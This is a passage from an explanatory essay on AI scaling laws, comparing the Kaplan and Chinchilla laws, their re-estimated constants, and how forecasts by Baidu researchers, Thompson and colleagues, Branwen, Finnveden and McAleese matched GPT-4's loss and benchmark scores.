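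The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and the printed formula did not fit them. Part of the problem was rounding. DeepMind's paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file had 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this difference inflates the data term by about 13%. DeepMind's researchers had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop before it had found the best constants. They confirmed this mistake, which also explains why their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

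| Constants | E | A | B | α | β | GPT-3 loss | GPT-4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 2.01 | 1.90 |

GPT-3's loss follows directly from its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, the three terms are 1.817, 0.059 and 0.132, which add up to 2.01 nats. For GPT-4, whose size is secret, the forecaster has to assume that the run was compute-optimal. Minimising the formula while holding 6ND equal to the compute gives

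N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

For 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute-optimal model has about 445 billion parameters and is trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.90 nats per token, the sum of an irreducible loss of 1.817, a parameter term of 0.043 and a data term of 0.041. These figures describe a hypothetical model, and OpenAI may have built something quite different.

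The original unrounded constants would instead give an optimum of about 200 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. DeepMind's two other methods for finding the best balance of parameters and tokens, which did not use this formula, support the re-estimate. Interpolating in DeepMind's table of optimal sizes gives roughly 400 billion parameters for GPT-4's compute.

Even the corrected constants are provisional. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the runs and finds that the estimates depend on whether the fit minimises errors in the loss or in its logarithm. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large as the newer formula's when extrapolating to bigger models and twice as large when extrapolating to more data, though the two errors were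 nearly equal at the farthest points.

### Why 1.42 and 1.90 cannot be compared

The older law's prediction for GPT-4, 1.42 nats, is well below 1.82, the re-estimated floor in the Chinchilla formula. This doesn't necessarily mean that either figure is wrong, because they are for different text, and some text is easier to predict. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while DeepMind used its own mixture of text, called MassiveText.

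The tokens differ as well. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token covers. Kaplan and colleagues used a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a vocabulary of 50,257, which produces tokens of 4.3 characters on average. DeepMind's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000. If a tokenizer produced tokens a fifth longer, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 1.70 instead of 1.42. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the large constants in their laws depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

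The floor also changes which part of the loss the exponent applies to. In the older law, the whole loss shrinks as compute grows, falling by 18% with the 64-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the Chinchilla formula, only the part above the floor shrinks. With the re-estimated constants, the same increase in compute reduces that part by more than half, from 0.19 to 0.08 nats, but reduces the total loss by only 5%.

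Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that the two exponents conflict less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as C^(−0.057) before their batch correction, while in the re-estimated Chinchilla formula the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178). Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as those in the 2020 paper, then fitted a power law without a floor. They roughly recovered the older exponent, so a curve with a floor can look like a power law without one over a limited range of small models.

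Yet GPT-3 was a large model, and its loss was still close to the straight line. At that scale, the re-estimated Chinchilla formula implies a slope only about a third as steep as that line. A lower floor for OpenAI's text might account for some of the difference, but checking this would require training both kinds of model on the same data.

### Larger models or more data

The laws also differed on how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data, while DeepMind recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 under Kaplan's law and roughly C^0.50 under DeepMind's.

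DeepMind blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly a training run's adjustments shrink as it goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and read off the loss at intermediate points. A run stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than a run planned to end there. Using those intermediate losses therefore makes small amounts of data look less useful than they are, which DeepMind argued leads to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

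Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and DeepMind scaling laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, because this gave cleaner trends. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be nearly all of a small one's. One of Kaplan's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and about 7 million with them. Pearce and Song trained five small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind had proposed.

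Their models had fewer than five million parameters, so the experiment alone would not be conclusive, but the calculation from the Chinchilla formula gives a similar answer. Gundlach and colleagues, who also draw on *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), add a third cause, a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of every run. The warm-up takes up a larger share of training for small models because they need only short runs.

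The field had followed the 2020 advice, and most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from December 2021, was one of them. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the smaller models in the Gopher family followed a power law from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher clearly departed from it on many datasets. The paper left open whether Gopher had been trained for too short a time or the power law was bending. The Chinchilla formula supports the first explanation, because it predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens can't reach a loss below 1.95 nats. Chinchilla was later trained with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

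By the re-estimated formula, a balanced run could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute, and the waste grows with scale. If OpenAI had kept to the 2020 exponents from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it would have trained a model of about 3.6 trillion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens and reached a loss of 1.93 nats instead of 1.90. A balanced run could reach 1.93 with less than a quarter of the compute. Assuming the Chinchilla law is true, Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result for 2023, estimating that following the older advice would take 3.7 times as much compute. They caution that nobody knows which recipe many developers used.

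A factor of about four is less than a year's growth in compute at recent rates. A forecaster who relied on the 2020 advice would therefore have been very wrong about the shape of GPT-4-sized models, but would have misjudged the loss they could reach by only a few hundredths of a nat.

### OpenAI's own prediction

OpenAI could avoid most of these problems because it had its own small runs to extrapolate from. It accurately forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss term to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, without using partial results from the main run. It measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data.

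If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest of these small runs used at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as GPT-2. In that sense, runs large enough to predict GPT-4's loss were already affordable in 2019, though the model's training methods did not yet exist.

The result is good evidence that loss was predictable over four orders of magnitude for a developer that controlled every run. It is weaker evidence about scaling laws in general, because OpenAI designed its software and optimisation methods to make small and large runs behave alike. It did so because a run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to tune by trial and error. A large model can depart from the trend of smaller models in its family when the training data doesn't grow with model size, as Gopher did.

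OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's loss does not let us check the forecasts of 1.42 or 1.90 nats, because OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants and measured the loss on code rather than general text.

The loss forecast didn't predict what GPT-4 would be able to do. OpenAI made a separate forecast for programming problems, fitted to the pass rates of smaller models, and wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse the larger they were, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

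## What did researchers conclude when they applied scaling laws in 2019 and 2020?

Like the forecaster in the test, several people in 2019 and 2020 extended learning curves to much larger models, but they disagreed about what the results meant. In 2019, researchers at Baidu calculated that the language models they wanted would take decades or longer to train on existing hardware. In May 2020, Gwern Branwen read the GPT-3 results and argued for a model at least a hundred times larger. In July, a group based mainly at MIT concluded that deep learning was becoming unaffordable. None of them predicted what the larger models would be able to do.

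### An 84-year training run

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, chose a target error for each of five tasks, including two kinds of language modelling. They then used learning curves that Baidu had published in 2017 to calculate how much data and how large a model would be needed to reach each target. For language, they set the target near the estimated entropy of English, which is the lowest loss any model could achieve. The estimate goes back to 1951, when Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text.

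This is their row for models that predict the next word:

| Best loss | Target loss | Current data | α | β (data) | σ | β (model) | Data growth | Model growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 768 million words | 13.0 | −0.066 | 9.4 × 10^−4 | 0.68 | 100× | 23× |

The first two constants give the loss for m words of training data, 13.0·m^(−0.066). The other two give the model size that suits that much data, which grows as m^0.68. Lowering the loss by 26% then requires

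data: (3.37 / 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100 times as much

parameters: 100^0.68 ≈ 23 times as many

Across the five tasks, the data had to grow by a factor of 33 to 971 and the models by a factor of 6.6 to 456. Models that predict the next character needed the largest increases in both.

Hestness and colleagues posted the paper online in September 2019, eight months before GPT-3. The table below compares GPT-3 with their two language targets. The compute figures come from their training times, which assume one chip similar to Nvidia's V100 running at 80% of peak speed. GPT-3's word and character counts assume 4.3 characters per token.

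| | Word target | Character target | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 77 billion words | 3.4 trillion characters | about 250 billion words, or 1.3 trillion characters |
| Parameters | 23.8 billion | 146 billion | 175 billion |
| Compute | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per pass through the data | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP per pass | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Time on one chip | 84 years | 9,600 years | almost 800 years |

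GPT-3 exceeded the word target on every row and was larger than the character model. It probably also reached the target loss. Both language targets equal 0.70 bits per character, and GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character. However, the comparison is loose because OpenAI measured GPT-3 on web text, while the Baidu curves came from a dataset of shuffled sentences, where a model can't use the previous sentence to help predict the next one.

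The estimate of "decades to centuries" of training is therefore for a single chip, and nobody trains a large model on one chip. In a case study, Hestness and colleagues switched to a version of the word model that needed less compute and spread it over 2,048 chips, which cut a pass through the data to about a week. They worried more about memory, since even this version needed 114 gigabytes and a chip had 16 or 32, and they advised hardware designers to add more. They also expected models to "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters", which was a good forecast.

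All of this was for recurrent networks, which have to finish one word before starting the next, even in training. A Transformer can train on all the words of a passage at once, so it makes better use of the chips. Hestness and colleagues treated recurrent networks as the best available design for language and projected how much compute they would need. The model sizes they calculated turned out to be realistic, but the companies that built models of those sizes used Transformers.

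### Error rates from a thousand papers

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 research papers, recorded the error rates and any compute details in them, and fitted regression lines, without training large networks themselves. They had the most data for ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model must name the main object in a photograph, and found that the error rate was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.11. Compute therefore has to grow as about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate (the 95% interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9). At that rate, halving the error takes about 2^9, or 512, times as much compute.

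They argue on theoretical grounds that training compute rises with at least the fourth power of the reduction in error. Statistical error typically falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the model has more parameters than there are examples, as was common in image recognition, it has to grow fourfold too. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises 16-fold.

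Thompson and colleagues then projected what it would cost to reach specific error rates and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". In July 2022 they published a revised version covering 1,527 papers, with new projections. The table shows the power-law forecasts from both versions. The error columns give 100 minus the best score on each benchmark.

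| Target error | 2020 projection | 2022 projection | Error in 2020 | Error in mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10^28 FLOP, $10^11 | 10^26 FLOP, $10^9 | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| MS COCO (finding objects in photographs), 30% | 10^32 FLOP, $10^15 | 10^23 FLOP, $10^6 | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage), 2% | 10^24 FLOP, $10^7 | 10^29 FLOP, $10^12 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text), 2% | 10^52 FLOP, $10^35 | 10^39 FLOP, $10^22 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
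| WMT 2014 (English to French), 30% | 10^32 FLOP, $10^15 | none | 54.4% | 53.6% |

By mid-2022 no system had reached any of these targets, so in that narrow sense the pessimism held up. (Results on SQuAD did not get worse. The revision counts only exact matches as correct, which also makes 2% a harder target.)

But the projections were very unstable. The projected cost of reaching 30% error on COCO fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million in two years. The 2020 regression implied that compute grows as roughly the fiftieth power of performance on that benchmark, while the 2022 regression, based on 20 models, implied the sixteenth power. The SQuAD and CoNLL estimates are based on 12 models each. Extrapolating such an uncertain exponent over many orders of magnitude gives an almost meaningless number.

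Even for ImageNet, the costs that Thompson and colleagues projected match a fourteenth power rather than the well-known ninth. They projected that cutting error from 11.5% to 5% would take 10^5 times as much compute, whereas the ninth power implies 1,800 times as much. The fourteenth power is a second estimate in the same paper, which calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In the 2022 revision, this estimate fell to 10.8, and the extra compute for 5% error fell to a factor of 567. The first estimate rose from nine to about 12, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 2020 version counted the operations in one pass through the network, while the revision counted all the operations in training.

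Some of the targets also had little to do with compute. WMT scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words counts as partly wrong. The 2020 paper estimated that reaching 10% error would cost $10^35, but a professional translator could not reach it either. Thompson and colleagues dropped translation from the projections in 2022 because the systems varied too little in compute to give a reliable slope. ImageNet has a similar problem at the 1% target because some of its labels are wrong. Branwen pointed out that one image model already agreed with the corrected labels better than the original labels did.

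The revision put the cost of reaching 5% error on ImageNet at a billion dollars. The largest AI companies can now afford that, but it is unclear whether anyone would spend so much on classifying photographs.

Branwen's main complaint, in the July 2020 forum discussion *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, was that Thompson and colleagues had collected numbers from unrelated papers. They had ignored the controlled experiments in which researchers train one design at many sizes, including those of Kaplan and colleagues. The criticism was fair because papers differ in much besides compute, and noisy compute figures tend to flatten the fitted line, which makes each improvement seem to require more compute than it does.

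In the revised version, Thompson and colleagues cite that literature and argue that a steep curve within one family of models can mislead, because it may only mean that the family's small models are bad. Their example is NASNet, an image-recognition family whose published curve implied that a version with as much compute as the largest vision models would beat the best result by more than two points. No such version had appeared. This is a reasonable warning about extrapolating from small models, but GPT-3 had already shown that the trend for language models continued at large scale. Thompson and colleagues left generative language models out of their analysis because they wanted benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, which excluded the models for which the effects of scale were best documented.

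### The scaling hypothesis

Before GPT-3, Branwen had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, after which further scaling would be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the curves still hadn't bent. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) took this as support for the old and unpopular idea that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing larger and learning from more data. On this view, once researchers have a design that scales, they don't need to invent a separate mechanism for each ability, because a large enough network will learn the abilities that help it predict.

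The argument depends on what a model has to learn to keep lowering its loss. Early in training, the model improves a lot by learning crude facts, such as that "e" is more common than "z". Later it learns words, then which words occur together, then grammar. By then each improvement is tiny. Branwen gives the example of a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always getting the pronoun right, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Other errors are rarer still and affect the average even less, such as saying that ice cream melts in a freezer or that a character who died ten sentences ago is alive. But to avoid them, a model has to represent something about the world. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require most of what people mean by understanding.

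Branwen admitted that the argument had never been convincing on its own. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but reaching that loss might have required more text than exists, or a network far too large to build. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do.

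The essay contains a forecast for "a hypothetical GPT-4". With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the fitted curve gives a loss of 1.24 nats, compared with 1.42 for the compute GPT-4 actually used. For comparison, Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 had lowered it by only a quarter. The hypothetical next step, a reduction of 28%, would have been slightly larger than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the mistake made Branwen's case look weaker than it was.

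### How far to human-level prediction?

In a footnote, Branwen also estimated how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. Nobody had measured people on the text that OpenAI used, so the estimate came from two other benchmarks. On one, GPT-2 had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 43, against an extrapolated 12 for people. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, or 1.92 when it saw a few examples first, and OpenAI had put people between 1 and 2 without giving a source. Branwen's best guess was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which would put human-level loss at 0.86 nats. The required compute follows from the GPT-3 curve:

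2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86, so x ≈ 2.2 million

If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute would arrive around 2027. It would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If developers instead waited for prices to fall, and the price of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, it would cost $1 billion in 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and saw the 2027 date as a good reason to doubt that the compute trend would last. Epoch AI has since measured compute growth of five times a year, which would move that date to 2029.

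The human baseline is the weak part. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, which is close to the lower end of Shannon's range and is the figure Hestness and colleagues used as their target. That equals around 2.1 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was already lower than this, yet the essay's other baseline implies that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

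Later experiments support the second answer. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people did worse on web text than even GPT-2-large, the second-largest of the four GPT-2 models, both at naming the next token and at assigning probabilities. Language models had therefore passed human-level text prediction in 2019, and hardly anyone noticed, because GPT-2 was worse than a person at nearly everything people use language for. A forecaster who equated human-level loss with human-level ability would have predicted that ability years too early with one baseline and possibly years too late with the other.

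### Similar curves, opposite conclusions

The disagreement didn't come from the steepness of the curves. The table shows how much more compute each curve requires to halve the error.

| Curve | What is halved | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's word models | Loss | about 46 million times |
| GPT-3 fit, used by Branwen | Loss | about 1.9 million times |
| Thompson and colleagues, ImageNet, fourteenth power | Error rate | about 16,000 times |
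| Thompson and colleagues, ImageNet, ninth power | Error rate | 512 times |

Loss and error rate are different quantities, so the rows don't measure equal amounts of progress. Still, the optimist relied on a curve with far worse returns than the one Thompson and colleagues called unsustainable.

Much of the difference in these conclusions comes from which quantity each author held fixed. Under any shallow power law, a distant target looks hopelessly expensive. Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching 5% and 1% error, and Branwen estimated that human-level prediction would cost $10 trillion. The same law looks much more promising when one starts with a budget and estimates what it would buy. Branwen thought that $10 million to $100 million would pay for a model with trillions of parameters, and that the model would be worth far more than that. The estimated cost of GPT-4's compute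 was near the top of that range.

Thompson and colleagues also differed from Branwen on what counted as expensive. Thompson and colleagues started from training runs that cost about a million dollars and worried that costs would rise as fast as compute. Branwen considered GPT-3's cost of roughly $5 million trivial compared with the Manhattan Project and particle accelerators, but thought few organisations would act on this. The essay describes Google's laboratories as lacking the conviction to compete and calls an arms race unlikely. This was wrong, and a forecaster with the compute table would have avoided the mistake.

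Hestness and colleagues kept the network design fixed, so their compute estimates applied to recurrent networks. Thompson and colleagues allowed for better algorithms and estimated that three years of improvement were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but they thought only a much larger change could keep progress going. One remedy they discussed was an automated search for more efficient network designs. Branwen, who had once been keen on such searches, wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that they had been a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model.

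The hardest disagreement to settle in 2020, even among people who accepted the same scaling curves, was over how useful a lower loss would be. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* sets out the enthusiasts' case, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling, and rejects its conclusion. Its author expected larger models to produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but to stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and thought that little would come of it. GPT-4's results count against this, especially its large gain over GPT-3.5 on the LSAT, which largely tests reasoning.

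Nobody could have derived that result from the loss curve, and Branwen did not try to. In the essay, Branwen asked what abilities another 30% reduction in loss would bring, and answered "I don't know." According to a later footnote, by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

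## How well did extrapolated benchmark scores match GPT-4?

The published extrapolations came fairly close to GPT-4's average scores but were much less reliable on individual benchmarks. The extrapolations that people compared with GPT-4 also used results from 2022 or later, so they show how well someone could have forecast its scores with the data available in spring 2022 or later. They are weak evidence about what anyone could have predicted in 2019 or 2020.

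### Extending GPT-3's scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) extends the benchmark curves in the GPT-3 paper to larger models. It uses OpenAI's results for eight model sizes in 11 categories of task, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale, with random guessing at 0% and the best possible score at 100%. On a four-choice test where the best possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. Finnveden often guessed the best possible score. Where OpenAI had reported a human score, Finnveden set the best possible score about five points above it.

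Finnveden then plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the Kaplan laws recommended for the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Plotting scores against model size would have been simpler, but it would have understated the gains from a larger model with well-balanced size and training data. Using loss avoids this problem if models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, regardless of how they reached it. Finnveden was willing to assume this, at least for averages over many benchmarks.

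Scores in most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Scores on all three stayed flat for most of the range and then began to rise. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and thought the S-curves gave a better median guess, though one more likely to be too low than too high.

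Finnveden converted loss to compute using the more pessimistic of the two Kaplan laws that contradict each other at large scale. Under that law, cutting the loss by 10% takes about 11 times as much compute. Extrapolating the curves this way, near-optimal performance would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase were enough, and thought that five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. Better software might reduce the compute needed by about one order of magnitude.

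Checking this forecast requires estimating a new model's position on the horizontal axis and comparing its scores with the curves at that point, because the forecast included no date or score for any particular model.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The first chance to test the extrapolations came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. The curves in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) still used only GPT-3's scores, so PaLM's results were an out-of-sample test.

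PaLM's average was almost exactly on trend. Its scores on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were also on trend, and its SuperGLUE score was above it. Its scores were below trend on question answering, sentence completion and Winograd problems, in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because it depends on how one weights the categories, and counting SuperGLUE's eight tests the same as one small category is arbitrary. Google had improved its methods since GPT-3, so a result exactly on a trend based only on compute is slightly disappointing.

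In May 2023, Finnveden (2023) added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 to the graphs in the series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Finnveden had already refitted the curves to include PaLM's scores and replaced the Kaplan loss on the horizontal axis with the Chinchilla formula, both from spring 2022. The Chinchilla formula gives a better way to allocate compute, so this change alone makes the curves predict faster progress. GPT-4 would probably have beaten the original 2020 curves by more than it beat the refitted ones.

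PaLM-2's results were not very informative. Google had not published the model's size, so Finnveden used figures leaked to CNBC, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Given uncertainty about the leak and the training recipe, the plausible range was 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. PaLM-2's average score fitted both ends of that range about equally well.

Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed that OpenAI had balanced model size and training data as the Chinchilla formula recommends. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original exercise. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and matched it on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. It scored below the curve on WinoGrande, a harder version of the Winograd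 problems, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Its average across the four was on trend. As with PaLM, Finnveden would have expected slightly better performance, given two years of improvements in methods.

Four nearly saturated benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about more than 20. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on several other benchmarks from the GPT-3 paper, using a fixed set of prompts.

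| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4, OpenAI | GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues | Finnveden's refitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | Science questions | – | 98.9 | – |
| ARC, challenge set | Science questions | 96.3 | 94.9 | above |
| RACE, middle school | Reading comprehension | – | 93.5 | – |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 95.3 | 92.4 | on trend |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | – | 92.3 | – |
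| RACE, high school | Reading comprehension | – | 91.8 | – |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | 87.5 | 86.7 | below |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | 78.9 | below |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | – | 78.6 | – |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | – | 60.3 | – |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | – | 48.4 | – |

These scores roughly test a remark in the 2020 post that models were "unlikely to beat many of these benchmarks" with the next hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. If 90% counts as beating a benchmark, GPT-4 beat six of these 11. The remark was therefore too cautious if it meant that models would beat only a few benchmarks, though it was right if it meant only that many would remain unbeaten.

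The marking method may explain why some benchmarks remained unsolved. The factual questions require an exact match, so a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. On LAMBADA, an earlier OpenAI model without chat training scored 84.9, higher than GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 had trouble with the format. DROP is a clearer example of an unsolved benchmark, because it was the only one in OpenAI's comparison where a specialised system still did better than GPT-4.

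GPT-4 also benefited from better methods, so its scores don't isolate the effect of compute. Finnveden had allowed for this, writing that it would be no surprise if methods became one or two orders of magnitude more efficient within five years.

### A forecast from February 2023

Stephen McAleese, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published a more specific forecast a month before GPT-4's release. As in the retrodiction, he estimated loss from compute and then benchmark scores from loss.

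McAleese estimated GPT-4's training compute from hardware, assuming that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months. The median estimate was 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. To calculate the loss, McAleese assumed 175 billion parameters and four trillion tokens, which would take even less compute, 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This gives a loss of 1.87 nats with the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper.

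In the last step, McAleese fitted a straight line to the calculated losses and MMLU scores of five models. The table adds the losses calculated with the constants re-estimated in 2024, and a row for GPT-4 with its estimated compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Loss, printed constants | Loss, re-estimated constants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) | 2.13 | 2.14 | 27% |
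| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 44% |
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 1.93 | 1.97 | 68% |
| PaLM | 1.92 | 1.95 | 69% |
| GPT-4, not used in the fit | 1.83 | 1.90 | 86% |

The least-squares line for the printed constants is

MMLU = 459.3 − 203.1 × loss

and at McAleese's loss of 1.873 it gives 78.9%. That is the figure in the original post, although McAleese's retrospective after the release puts the prediction at 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

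A forecaster with the compute table would have avoided the fourfold error in compute. With 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.830 and a score of 87.7%, only 1.3 points too high. This close match isn't strong support for the method, because it depends on constants that were wrong. With the re-estimated constants and a new line through the same five scores, the prediction is about 79%. That line doesn't reach GPT-4's actual score of 86.4% until about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 times GPT-4's compute.

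The score step is this sensitive because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in MMLU score. On the first line, a 0.05-nat drop in loss corresponds to a ten-point gain. The calculated losses of GPT-3 and Gopher differ by only 0.01 nats, but Gopher scored 16 points higher, so something other than calculated loss strongly affects the score. The straight line is also a poor choice near the top of the scale because it passes 100% at a loss of 1.77, which a large enough training run can reach according to the Chinchilla formula.

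### Is that an 8% error or a 50% error?

McAleese's retrospective called the MMLU forecast fairly accurate, with an error of 8%. A reader replied that it had predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 actually made. Both calculations are correct:

error in the score: (86.4 − 79.4) / 86.4 = 8%

error in the number of mistakes: (20.6 − 13.6) / 13.6 = 51%

The reader argued that small differences near 100% can matter enormously. An airline whose flights arrive safely 99% of the time differs by less than one percentage point from one whose flights arrive safely 99.99999% of the time, but nobody would fly with the first. McAleese answered that percentage error is normally calculated relative to the true value, and that students who score 91% and 99% on a test both get an A.

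When scores are this high, counting mistakes is the safer way to measure a forecast's error. The best published MMLU result before GPT-4 was 75.2%. A forecast of no improvement would have had an error of only 13% by McAleese's measure, but it would have overestimated the number of mistakes by 82%. McAleese's forecast was closer, though it predicted less than 40% of the improvement over the previous record.

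The forecast could not have been made before spring 2022, a few months before GPT-4 finished training, because it used the Chinchilla formula from March 2022 and PaLM's score from that April. Of the five models behind the line, only GPT-3 was public in early 2021. McAleese was therefore mistaken in writing that the forecast could have appeared in early 2021 without much loss of accuracy because it relied mostly on data from 2020 and 2021.

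In early 2021 a forecaster would have had MMLU scores for four sizes of GPT-3, three of which scored at chance. A straight line through the two largest, plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches about 74% at GPT-4's compute, which implies roughly twice as many mistakes as GPT-4 made. A line fitted to all four reaches about 62%, or roughly three times as many mistakes. Both forecasts would still have been useful, since they predict a large improvement on GPT-3's 43.9%. But the choice between them is arbitrary. An S-curve could have predicted almost any score, because four points with only one above chance don't show where the curve will bend.

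### Backtests on many models

A single forecast can be right or wrong by luck. David Owen's study for Epoch AI, published in 2023, measured how large the errors usually are. It covers 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and works as follows:

1. Use a scaling law to calculate each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens.
2. Convert the loss to "scaled compute", the amount that a run with the best balance of size and data would need to reach it.
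3. Fit an S-curve of benchmark score against scaled compute, leaving out the models above some cutoff.
4. Extend the curve to the models left out and compare it with their actual scores.

The second step puts models trained with different recipes on one compute axis. For example, the re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives GPT-3 a scaled compute of about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 60% of the compute used to train it.

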